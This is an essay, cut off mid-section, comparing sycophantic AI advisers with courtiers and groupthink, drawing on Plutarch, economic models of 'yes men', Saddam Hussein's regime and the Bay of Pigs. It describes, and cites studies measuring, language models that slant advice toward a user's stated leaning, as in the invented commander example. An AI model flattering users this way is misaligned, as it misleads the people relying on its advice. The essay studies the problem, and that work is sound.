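# Sycophantic AI advisers compared with courtiers and groupthink

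## Three ways in which advice bends toward the leader

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising someone more than the evidence supports. Complaints about it in human advisers are ancient. Since 2022, AI researchers have used the same word for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers often shift toward what the user already believes. Human advisers do this for at least two well-known reasons. Some flatter for reward, as courtiers do, and some suppress their doubts to keep a group united, which psychologists call groupthink. Whether sycophantic AI is a new danger, or the old one made easier to obtain and harder to notice, depends on how closely its failure resembles theirs.

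### One question, three answers

Suppose a military commander asks whether to launch an operation on Friday, after hinting that the answer should be yes. That hint is the commander's stated view, meaning an opinion or leaning that someone reveals before getting advice. The supply annex plainly shows a flaw in the plan, which needs four days of fuel when the depot holds only two.

The commander first asks a deputy who is hoping for promotion. The deputy has read the annex and privately thinks the operation is unlikely to succeed. But the commander signs the promotion list, and the last officer who objected was reassigned to run a warehouse. The deputy says fuel is "tight but workable" and recommends going ahead.

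In the next case, the commander consults a council of six people who have served together for years and are not afraid to disagree. Two of them notice the fuel figure, but each assumes the others must have dealt with it, because they are capable and everyone seems content. Neither mentions it, and all six tell the commander yes.

Finally the commander pastes the plan and its annex into a language model and adds, "I'm inclined to go on Friday." The reply calls the plan well prepared, gives five reasons in favour, and mentions fuel near the end as something to monitor. If the commander had written "I'm inclined to call it off", fuel would have come at the top.

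These answers might be nearly identical on paper, but they differ in what happened to the objection. The deputy still holds it and would probably tell a different boss. In the council, nobody quite holds it. The model will raise it if the commander thinks to change one sentence in the request.

The scene is invented, but economists have measured the kind of slant shown in the model's reply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants worked through decision tasks, said which way they were leaning, and in some cases talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. A chatbot can slant an answer this way without saying anything false, just by selecting which true things to include.

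### The courtier

The deputy's case is an example of courtier dynamics, in which advisers slant what they say because the leader controls their rewards, position or safety. Their own beliefs don't change.

Plutarch, a Greek writer of the first and second centuries AD, wrote an essay on telling a flatterer from a friend. His central point is that self-love makes each man "his own foremost and greatest flatterer", so an outsider who flatters him merely confirms what he already wished to think. Plutarch worries very little about the crude hanger-on angling for a dinner. He thinks the dangerous flatterer is sober and busy, plays the part of a serious friend, and never seems to flatter. To detect him, Plutarch suggests pretending to change your mind, praising what you condemned yesterday, and watching whether your companion changes his mind too. AI researchers now do much the same with matched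 prompts, two requests identical except for the user's stated view, and measure sycophancy by the difference between the answers.

Some fourteen centuries later, Niccolò Machiavelli treated flattery as a management problem in chapter 23 of *The Prince*. A ruler can keep flatterers away only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but if everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him. Machiavelli therefore advises the prince to choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak frankly, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask about everything, make it clear that he favours frankness, show anger at anyone who withholds the truth, and decide alone. Machiavelli expects counsellors to follow their own interests unless something constrains them. He also thinks the arrangement won't help a prince who is not wise himself, because such a prince will never take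 good advice.

Both men wrote from history and from knowing powerful people, and neither tested his claims. Still, both put much of the blame on the person being flattered, and that applies with little change to a commander using an AI adviser.

### The close group

The council differs from the courtier's pattern because nobody in it was trying to gain anything. In *Groupthink*, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave this name to what happens when a close group's search for agreement overrides realistic judgement of the options. He developed the idea in the early 1970s from American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Groupthink can occur without a leader who has a view, because members may go along with whatever the majority favours.

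Janis distinguished two ways that group members suppress their doubts. A member may stay silent deliberately, for fear that the leader or the others will punish dissent, or may have absorbed the group's norms so thoroughly that they suppress critical thoughts without deciding to. Janis counted only the second as groupthink. As people feel more accepted by a group, they have less to fear from speaking up, so deliberate self-censorship should fall. But they also become more reluctant to create disunity, which inclines them to believe that the proposal under discussion is sound. Members go easy on an idea, Janis wrote, "even in their own thinking". A leader who makes members feel safe may therefore reduce deliberate self-censorship while strengthening groupthink.

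The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definition. Janis's symptoms of groupthink include members who knowingly keep quiet about their misgivings and direct pressure on anyone who voices a doubt, both of which look much like the deputy's situation. He also thought that a close group with defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry can decide better than any of its members working alone.

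### The language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. At that stage it continues text fluently but is a poor adviser, so the developers add preference training. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

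This procedure trains models to produce whatever the people choosing favoured. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training in which models learn to optimise for human approval, which is not necessarily the same as being truthful or helpful. If people like hearing that they are right, the training passes some of that preference on to the model. When the commander asks about Friday, the request also contains both the fuel figures and the commander's leaning as text, and both can shape the reply.

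The word "sycophancy" fits this awkwardly because it implies a self-interested schemer. It has done so since its origins in Athens, where, according to Batzner and colleagues, it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal advantage. Some writers attribute similar motives to machines. *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, a Genealogies of Modernity essay comparing chatbots with the flatterers around a prince, says that AI "intends to flatter us". Most researchers are more careful. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in what a model produces and assume no motive, because experiments can rarely observe one. This usage is safer, and it lets the same definition cover the deputy, the council and the model without assuming why each of them agreed.

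It also leaves open when agreement becomes excessive. A popular definition in the field, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes, is a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That works for arithmetic. It works less well for "should we launch?", where nobody knows the right answer on the day. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

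1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description.
2. The answer shifts toward the cue.
3. The shift damages the answer as a piece of reasoning, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or dropping a relevant alternative.

The commander's exchange with the model meets all three conditions, because the commander's stated view led the model to move a decisive shortage to a footnote. A warm tone alone would not meet them, nor would approval of a good plan. The test has been tried on only 48 items so far, and its third condition requires judgement. Still, the test is right not to treat agreement alone as a fault in an adviser.

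Validating a person is different from agreeing with a false claim. If the commander writes that the depot holds four days of fuel and the model agrees, someone can check the depot. If the commander asks, "Was I right to overrule my supply officer?" and the model replies that decisive leadership is never easy, there is nothing to check. Researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for validating a person's actions, feelings or self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains it through the sociological idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to uphold. An answer can protect face by affirming conduct that was wrong or by withholding a correction the person needed.

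Plutarch's trick also works on chatbots. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave chatbots both sides of the same quarrels, drawn from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, while the parent describes the same evening as a much-needed night out with coworkers. Both were told they were not at fault. The matching verdicts are suspect regardless of who was right about the dinner.

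Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model can agree without praising or praise without agreeing. A commander who has learned to distrust compliments may therefore still miss the slant in a businesslike reply. Researchers have mostly studied open agreement with a checkable error, which was the subject of 44 of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed. Only a handful looked at quieter ways of sparing a person's feelings or self-image.

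### Four questions for the comparison

The three failures can also add to one another, since the council may consult the model and the deputy may well have written the prompt. In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army's staff college, link the groupthink of the Bay of Pigs to AI built as a compliant assistant. They warn that human and machine bias could reinforce each other. Their argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on how closely the cases resemble each other, which four questions help to test.

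The deputy's reward for agreeing comes later, from the commander, which is why Machiavelli could hope to fix the problem by changing what earns favour. A council member who agrees immediately gets the comfort of belonging from everyone present. The model's reward was a score during training, based on the choices of people who had never heard of this commander, so the commander cannot fix the problem by changing whom to promote.

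The information lost differs in each case. The deputy withholds a finished judgement. The council loses a worry while it is still half-formed, along with the enquiries that would have followed from it. The model's reply may lose only emphasis, since it still mentions the fuel and a patient reader could notice it. That loss could matter a lot or rather little. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the slanted chatbot still moved people, on average, away from their first leaning.

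The three kinds of bias differ in how easily a leader can detect them. A commander who distrusts the deputy can ask who stands to gain from the advice. Bias is harder to detect when six friends agree, because they sound like six separate checks on the plan. With a model, the commander must first suspect a problem, but can then run Plutarch's test in a minute by opening a new conversation, claiming the opposite view, and seeing whether the model agrees again.

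Chatbots can supply agreement to people whom human flatterers would ignore. Plutarch observed that flatterers leave poor and obscure people alone and gather around the renowned and powerful. A courtier needs a court to support him, and a close-knit council takes years to form. An essay in Time compares chatbots to the flatterers of royal courts and concludes that "we're all royals" now. A deputy has one commander to please, but a single model answers a great many people at once, so any bias it acquired in training can reach all of them.

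## How rewards lead human advisers to agree

The deputy who called two days of fuel "workable" served a commander who sent objectors to run a warehouse. But even a commander who wants the truth and pays for careful work can get the same answer. Economists have modeled how this happens even when the commander isn't vain and the deputy isn't a coward.

### A reward for matching the boss

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a boss who needs an estimate, such as how many days a campaign will last. The harder her adviser works on it, the more accurate his estimate becomes. But she can't see how hard he works and will never learn the true figure, so she can only compare his report with her own rough estimate. Since a careful report and her estimate should both be close to the truth, they should also be close to each other. She therefore pays him more the closer his report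 is to her estimate.

This works well enough while the adviser knows nothing about the boss's view. Once he can learn something about it, he has a second way to earn the money. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that retells the model in plain words, points out that the pay scheme may richly reward time spent studying the boss, although that time is pure waste to her.

Suppose the adviser's investigation points to 40 days and the boss privately thinks 60. Neither has any other direct evidence. Each estimate has an error variance (the average squared error) of 50, so a typical miss is about seven days. The adviser has also overheard a remark suggesting that the boss thinks 60, but the remark is a noisy guide to her view, with a variance of 100.

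He earns most by guessing her number, so he reports his best estimate of it. His own finding is evidence about her number because both are estimates of the same true value. The two can differ because of his error and hers, so as an estimate of her number, his finding has a variance of 50 + 50 = 100. The remark also has a variance of 100, so he gives the remark and his finding equal weight and reports 50, halfway between 40 and 60.

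The boss treats the adviser's report of 50 as independent evidence from someone as accurate as she is, so she averages it with her own estimate of 60 and settles on 55. Because his report already includes part of her opinion, she counts that part twice. If he had told her his own estimate of 40, she would have settled on 50, which is what the two estimates together support.

A shrewder boss ends up with the same estimate. She may know that the adviser's 50 is half finding and half hint, but she doesn't know exactly what he overheard. Working backwards from 50, she estimates his finding at 40, but the noise in the hint adds to the error in that estimate and brings its variance to 150. It therefore deserves only a quarter of the weight in her final estimate, and a quarter of 40 plus three-quarters of 60 is 55 again. Because she understands the shading, she knows to be less sure of the 55, but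 she still can't recover the adviser's information.

The damage grows with what the adviser knows about her. Keeping everything else the same:

| What he has heard of her view | His report | Her final estimate | Variance of her remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| A vague hint (variance 100) | 50 | 55 | 37.5 |
| A clear hint (variance 25) | 56 | 58 | 45 |
| The exact figure | 60 | 60 | 50 |

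With no adviser, her error variance would be 50, so in the last row his work is worth nothing to her, however hard he worked. An unsuspecting boss would still take it as confirmation.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay. An adviser on a flat salary gains nothing by guessing what the boss thinks, but he also gains nothing by researching the question. The firm therefore has to choose between advisers who work hard but shade their advice toward the boss's view and advisers who are honest but work less. Prendergast also expects firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more than they otherwise would. That makes sense, since a boss has less reason to let advice decide anything when it partly repeats her own opinion. None of this depends on the adviser being timid, because the waste remains even when workers don't mind risk. Preference training rewards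 chatbots in a similar way, since it scores an answer by someone's opinion of it, and according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) it makes them more sycophantic.

Prendergast's model explains why advisers use hints about the boss's opinion, but not why bosses give so many. If hints do this much harm, a sensible boss should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, yet real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs early. Overcoming Bias suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own. A manager whose staff all disagree with her looks incompetent to her superiors, who judge her the same way she judges her staff. She therefore wants her staff to agree even when she learns nothing from it, and she also wants to look like someone who welcomes dissent. This is speculation, with no data behind it.

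An adviser may also shade his advice when nobody rewards him for agreeing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser and the leader both want the best project chosen, but the adviser puts no value on the leader's other option, which is to choose none of them. Suppose the deputy knows that an attack by the mountain road would go best, while an attack along the coast looks better to anyone without his knowledge. If he recommends the mountains, the commander may call off the attack. He therefore recommends the coast, which the commander is readier to accept, and both end up worse off than if the commander had trusted him about the mountains. The paper finds this when the option of doing nothing is moderately attractive to the leader.

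### Why paying by results may not help

In Prendergast's model, the problem arises because no one ever learns whether the advice was right. Many decisions do have a visible outcome, such as an attack that succeeds or fails. The natural remedy in those cases is to reward advisers for being right rather than for being close to the boss's view.

Robert Axelrod and Scott Page, two game theorists at the University of Michigan, showed in the journal PNAS in 2026 how this remedy can fail. They describe a rational sycophant, an adviser who backs a plan he expects to do harm on average, even though the reward for good advice equals the punishment for bad advice. This happens when a plan has a positive median and a negative mean, so it will probably turn out well, but its rare bad outcomes are severe enough to outweigh the good ones.

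A plan with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20 has an average result of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the leader should turn it down. But if the leader gives an adviser +1 when a plan he backed succeeds and −1 when it fails, backing this one earns the adviser 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 on average. The scheme rewards him for backing a bad plan because praise and blame are the same size, which looks fair, while the leader's possible loss is twenty times the possible gain. The punishment for failure would have to be nine times the reward for success just to make the adviser indifferent. Few leaders can punish an adviser in proportion to a lost war, and they can dismiss him only once.

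The leader won't find the adviser out quickly. Ten plans in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster, will all pass without one about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Suppose the leader can't tell whether the adviser is backing plans like these or much safer ones with a 1% chance of the same disaster, and thinks the two equally likely. One success lowers the probability that the plans are the dangerous kind from 50% to about 48%. After ten successes it is still about 28%. The leader would learn much more from a disaster, but too late for it to be useful. Meanwhile, any colleague who objects looks wrong nine times out of ten. Axelrod and Page conclude that a leader may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise counsel, so sycophants gain influence.

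In *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), the university's own account of the work, published by the Ford School of Public Policy, Page admits that he at first doubted there could be any rational reason for sycophancy beyond currying favour. The logic is sound, but "sycophant" may be too narrow a word for an adviser who sides with the most likely result. Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that a plan has a 10% chance of gaining 20 and a 90% chance of losing 1. The plan is now worth +1.1 on average, yet the same adviser expects −0.8 from backing it and will argue against it even if the leader loves it. He therefore looks like a flatterer when the leader favours gambles that usually succeed, but seems discouraging when the leader favours long shots. Prendergast's adviser, by contrast, agrees with the boss in both cases.

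Axelrod and Page cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch, and say that support for such decisions "may have been rational given the advisers' incentives". This describes what the incentives could produce, but it isn't evidence that any adviser weighed the odds and chose to keep quiet. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who knew most about the rocket seals argued against it, and their managers overruled them. Still, the model shows that a leader can't assume advice is honest just because advisers answer for results. Axelrod and Page would therefore prefer leaders to judge advisers on the quality of their reasoning.

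### Flattering the chief executive

In his *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001), Walter Block argued that economists were looking for yes-men in firms when "the real yes-men problem lies" in government. In his view, firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, but little or nothing similar corrects governments.

The evidence from companies supports only part of this. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006), James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed senior managers and chief executives at large American companies. They asked about particular acts over the previous year, such as complimenting the chief executive's insight, doing him a personal favour, or voicing agreement with an opinion the manager didn't fully share. Managers who did more of this were more likely to win seats on other companies' boards where their chief executive was already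 a director. It helped people who lacked the elite schooling and connections that usually lead to board seats. *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (2007), the pair's study of serving directors, found that ingratiating behaviour toward fellow directors also led to further board seats, though women and members of ethnic minorities gained less from it.

So advisers are rewarded for the behaviour that the models would predict. The rewards also favour people who are good at hiding what they are doing, like Plutarch's dangerous flatterer, who never seems to flatter. *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (Stern and Westphal, 2010) examines subtler ways of winning board seats at American companies, such as presenting a compliment as a request for advice, or resisting a little before accepting the boss's view. Managers with a background in politics, law or sales were more practised at these methods.

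Sun Hyun Park joined them for *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), which combined surveys of chief executives, other managers and directors with their companies' later results. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own strategic judgement and leadership more highly. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to persist.

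These surveys depend on people noticing flattery or admitting to it, and chief executives were not randomly assigned to be flattered. Stubborn chief executives may attract flatterers as well as be made stubborn by them. But the pattern still poses a problem for Block. A market may well punish a flattered company eventually, but it does so through years of bad results, which flattered chief executives learn to explain away.

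### Rulers who prefer the loyal

A chief executive who picks a brilliant deputy risks, at worst, losing the job to him, but a dictator who does so risks his life. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model on this difference in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier, or chief minister, will eventually hear from someone plotting against the ruler. A competent vizier can judge which plotters are likely to win, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre one can't tell, so he is safer to employ. Dictators therefore give up competence for loyalty, and weak and vulnerable dictators give up the most.

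Saddam Hussein's Iraq fits this closely. Coups had been bringing down Iraqi governments since the 1930s, and Saddam's own party had lost and regained power through them. The Special Republican Guard were the only troops allowed into Baghdad, and so the only ones well placed to overthrow the palace. According to James Lacey, an analyst who later studied the regime's records, other generals regarded their commander as an alcoholic and a fool. Lacey said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, a public discussion of the findings, that Saddam wanted a man too cowardly to plan a revolt and too stupid for anyone else to trust with one. Saddam put his younger son Qusay, who had barely seen combat, in charge of the wider Republican Guard. A senior Iraqi quoted in the NZ Herald said that Saddam gave key roles to the "uneducated, untalented and those who posed no threat to his leadership".

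The same fear affected daily work. A corps commander told the researchers that before any staff meeting he had to make sure all the spies were in the room, or officials in Baghdad would wonder what he was up to. He spent much time finding clever ways to invite the ones he wasn't supposed to know about. Saddam stopped units from coordinating their defence plans with neighbouring units because he assumed that generals who wanted to talk to one another were plotting against him.

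The pay models leave this out. Prendergast's boss has an able adviser and distorts his report by the way she rewards it, whereas Saddam had often left himself without able advisers before anyone wrote a report. He had a reason to do so, because generals in his country had often turned on the government, and he survived in office for 24 years. But it also left him with an army that fought foreign enemies badly and a staff that was poor at telling him about this weakness.

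### What Saddam's advisers told him

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave researchers a fallen ruler's files and many of his courtiers in custody, which students of flattery rarely get. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), written mainly by Kevin Woods, Lacey and Williamson Murray, drew on almost 700 captured documents and recordings and on dozens of interviews with senior officers and officials. The captives had good reason to blame Saddam, who could no longer hurt them, and some hoped to please their captors. The team trusted some far more than others. It interviewed General Raad Hamdani, who had commanded a Republican Guard corps, for more than 20 hours and found him truthful as far as his memory allowed. Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, remembered details impressively well except about his own actions.

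Many accounts describe advisers agreeing out of fear. In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that Saddam step down until there was peace. The next day, the minister's wife received his body in pieces. One of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's weapons industry, recalled that the other ministers then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay.

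At a conference in December 1995, Hamdani told Saddam and his commanders that the Americans could now see and destroy any heavy force Iraq built, and that the army should turn itself into light infantry and prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious. He said that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. The speakers due to follow had meant to say something similar, but they were afraid and changed their presentations. The air force, which had planned to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, reported two days later that it would be stronger by then. In December 2002, three months before the American invasion, a few Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about their troops. They lied to him again after his secretary met them first and told them, "You must make him happy."

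Greed also motivated people to tell Saddam what he wanted to hear. When he asked the weapons industry for things it couldn't build, its managers promised them anyway and later faked designs to show progress. Officials told the researchers that the managers acted out of fear, but the managers also received money and cars. Badly paid professors learned to exaggerate their results for similar rewards. None of them needed to know Saddam's own estimates to do this, only that he liked progress.

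Even Saddam Hussein's son Qusay hid bad news from him. Late in 2000 Saddam heard that about 70 military vehicles wouldn't run, and he told Qusay to deal with it. Qusay paid for repairs, and his inspector found the vehicles cleaned and freshly painted. At a second inspection, drivers tried to move them across the vehicle park, and not one would start. Qusay had already reported that the vehicles worked, so he ordered that nobody tell his father.

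Rewards and threats distorted what Saddam knew about his own forces, but they explain much less about his largest mistake, believing that the Americans would never fight their way to Baghdad. He had formed that belief largely on his own, from public events. The United States had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 dead, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. The United States had also stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, left Somalia after a small number of deaths, and fought Serbia from the air. Saddam also thought that France and Russia would protect him. His ministers probably reinforced these ideas by repeating them back to him.

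Bad information caused some of the trouble. Saddam had forbidden his intelligence services to analyse American intentions because he considered that his own speciality. Few officials could use the internet, and most of those who could were afraid of how the secret police would interpret the sites they visited. A review in the Indian magazine Open quotes the journalist Steve Coll's finding that Saddam saw President Clinton's limited air strikes as a sign of weakness, and that Clinton's government wouldn't talk to him about anything significant. An honest courtier could have told Saddam that his tanks were worn out, but it is less clear that anyone in Baghdad could have predicted what Washington would do.

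### When the leader hears the truth anyway

Some of Saddam's advisers did speak up. After the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, warned him in written reports that war with America was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting about the reports before Khazraji could finish, and later dismissed him. In October 1994, when Saddam wanted to invade Kuwait a second time, several division commanders gently told him that their troops weren't ready to fight Americans. He replied that they were counting losses when war was a spiritual battle.

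The historian Amatzia Baram gives such episodes more weight. In *Deterrence Lessons From Iraq* (2012), he used the captured records to argue that sycophancy and groupthink mattered less than one would expect. At key moments somebody usually objected, and some objectors kept both their jobs and Saddam's trust. Majid questioned the plan to attack Iran days before the 1980 invasion. In late 1990 Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, explained that Washington had sent too many troops to the Gulf to back down without a fight, but Saddam still put the chance of an American attack at no more than even. At a meeting in 2002, most of the senior people present thought that only full disclosure about Iraq's weapons programmes could prevent an American invasion. Saddam let them talk and then refused, arguing that nobody would believe Iraq now.

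The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The false reports were mostly about readiness, such as whether units had trained, vehicles ran or a new weapon existed. The open objections were mostly about strategy, and they came from people whose standing gave them some protection. Fear led subordinates to misreport facts, while Saddam disregarded much of the advice he got from those close to him. He made some of his worst decisions with little or no advice. He consulted only his son-in-law before invading Kuwait, and according to the American study he decided alone, at a holiday resort, to go to war with Iran. He shared his plans afterwards, at the meeting Baram describes.

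In its study, U.S. Joint Forces Command doubts that honest reports would have saved Saddam. It calls his way of deciding nearly mystical and suggests that he could easily have made a disastrous decision even with good information. It also doesn't think Hamdani's plan for fighting in the cities would have changed the result of the war, although the invaders would probably have suffered heavier losses.

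But advisers' fear of dissenting can also make a leader more likely to ignore dissent. After Hamdani gave his warning in 1995, Saddam could weigh it against the next few presentations, which the speakers had just rewritten to contradict it. A lone pessimist among confident optimists looks like a crank, even to a listener who is trying to be fair. Fear therefore does harm even when one adviser overcomes it, because it silences the people who would have backed him up. Saddam may have been less deluded than he seemed, though. According to the study, his rage at the conference was partly theatre, since he was also ordering research on how other countries had fought the Americans. He may have wanted the truth in private while making it too dangerous to say in a full room.

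### Putin before February 2022

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine looks like the same pattern, and commentators often describe it that way. There is far less evidence, because nobody has captured his government's files.

On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian state television showed Putin asking the members of his security council, one by one, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Flustered, Naryshkin then backed annexing the regions, which wasn't the question, and Putin corrected him. The broadcast shows what disagreeing with Putin in public would have felt like. It is weak evidence about the advice behind the decision to invade, because the meeting was staged and the troops were already in place.

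Warnings were publicly available in Moscow. On 3 February, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok wrote in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would fight and that nobody should expect a quick victory. It is unknown whether Putin read this or heard anything like it from his own staff.

The rest is inference, some of it by people with access to secret intelligence. William Burns, then director of the CIA, told Congress in March 2022 that Putin's circle of advisers had grown narrower and that questioning his judgement did not help anyone's career. Later that month the White House said that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, which the Kremlin rejected. That statement was about the fighting after the invasion and didn't cover what they had told him before it. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, Axelrod says that the presidents of Russia and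 the United States both reward advisers who agree with them. He thinks this probably contributed to the presidents' unwarranted optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran respectively. He infers the advice from the incentives, without a record of what the advisers said.

That reasoning is plausible, but in Putin's case there is a competing explanation. Many Western officials and analysts also expected Kyiv to fall within days, and they had no reason to please him. Russian intelligence officers could have sincerely made the same mistake. His overconfidence alone doesn't show whether his advisers lied to him, were honestly mistaken, or told him the truth and were ignored, and the archives that might settle the question are closed.

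## How a close group suppresses its doubts: the Bay of Pigs and the dispute over groupthink

Far more is known about the advice President John F. Kennedy received before the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, because the American government has published many of the planning papers. His advisers were able and had little to fear from him, and several criticised the plan. He still sent more than a thousand Cuban exiles ashore, and Fidel Castro's forces killed or captured most of them within three days. Janis began from the question Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?", and made the invasion his leading example of groupthink.

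### The plan and its assumptions

Kennedy inherited the operation from President Eisenhower. According to HSTalks, an educational lecture service, sending Cuban exiles to retake Cuba seemed to solve two problems for Eisenhower's government: a new communist country 90 miles from Florida and a large number of exiles demanding action. The CIA first planned a small landing to start a guerrilla war there. By mid-November 1960 Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, had concluded that Cuba had no organised underground to supply. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case on the decision, he then decided to rely mainly on the landing force.

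Kennedy first heard about the CIA's plan as president on 28 January 1961. According to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, the Defense Department told him that day that nothing the government had so far authorised would overthrow Castro. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to evaluate the plan. Their answer, the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* of 3 February, compared a ground force of 826 exiles and five tanks with a Cuban army of 32,000, including police, and a militia of at least 200,000. The chiefs thought the exiles could get ashore and resist the first attacks, but that Castro's army could eventually crush them unless many Cubans rose up or substantial reinforcements arrived.

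So the plan depended on a revolt. The planners' paper of 16 March, *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961), estimated that a quarter of the population would actively support a well-armed force that got ashore. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was less hopeful. In May, he told General Maxwell Taylor's inquiry into the disaster that he had understood the chance of uprisings to be four or five in ten, and that nobody had expected them to come fast enough to support the landing. The notes of his interview are in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

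The plan also got weaker as the date approached, because Kennedy wanted to be able to deny that the United States was behind it. The CIA had chosen a landing site near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where a beaten force could hide. The planners moved the landing to Zapata, the swampy area around the Bay of Pigs, because they needed an airstrip that the exiles' bombers could be said to have flown from. General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Joint Chiefs' staff, told the inquiry that the chiefs couldn't have considered the Zapata plan for more than 48 hours. If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to slip away through the swamp and fight on as guerrillas, but Wheeler admitted that his staff hadn't studied in detail whether they could.

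In a memorandum on 7 April, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered the navy to keep its escorting destroyers at least 20 miles from Cuba so that the United States could plausibly deny taking part. Just before the landing, Kennedy cancelled some of the air strikes meant to protect it. McNamara said the decision was made at the only meeting that neither he nor the chiefs attended.

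The exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's remaining aircraft sank a ship carrying much of their reserve ammunition, and no general uprising came. McNamara called what had happened "a gradual erosion of the plan". No single change had seemed bad enough to call off the invasion.

### What the Joint Chiefs meant by a "fair chance"

The Joint Chiefs concluded that the plan, despite its shortcomings, had "a fair chance of ultimate success". In the popular version of the story, they had privately put the odds at about 30%, but Kennedy did not know this and took the phrase as encouragement.

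Their memorandum gives no number. In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman traces the figure to David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the evaluation. Some fifteen years later, Gray told the historian Peter Wyden that the chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten, and that he was still troubled about not having insisted on figures. So the number comes from one man's memory of a disaster for which he partly blamed himself. Writers who retell the story tend to leave out this source. In another piece, Friedman presents 30% as the chiefs' agreed view. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a version in which the adviser had 25% in mind.

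The phrase caused confusion, whatever probability it was meant to express. Gray meant it as a warning, like a grade of C on a test, and McNamara recalled understanding it that way. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps and one of the chiefs, said he had taken it to mean that the plan should work. Supporters of the invasion quoted it in their briefing papers. More recently, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people what probability the words suggested, and their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

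Still, "concealed" is too strong a word. Anyone who read the whole memorandum would have learned that the supply arrangements were "marginal at best", that the exiles had no training in landing from the sea, and that the chiefs were judging the force from second- and third-hand reports. The chiefs were also assessing a landing at Trinidad, and Wheeler thought the one at Zapata had less than a fair chance.

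Friedman compares the advice to a Rorschach test, an inkblot in which people see what they are inclined to see. An adviser can please a leader this way without lying or meaning to flatter. Stating a number would have helped here, but numbers don't resolve every disagreement. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular house in Pakistan at anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and Obama complained that the debate had left him more confused.

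### Where each doubt stopped

In early February, Kennedy twice asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and wanted to know about any that remained, according to the A-Mark Foundation. Bundy replied on 8 February that the CIA and the Defense Department were quite enthusiastic, while the State Department took a much cooler view. Kennedy therefore knew early on that his government was divided, but the doubts later weakened or disappeared.

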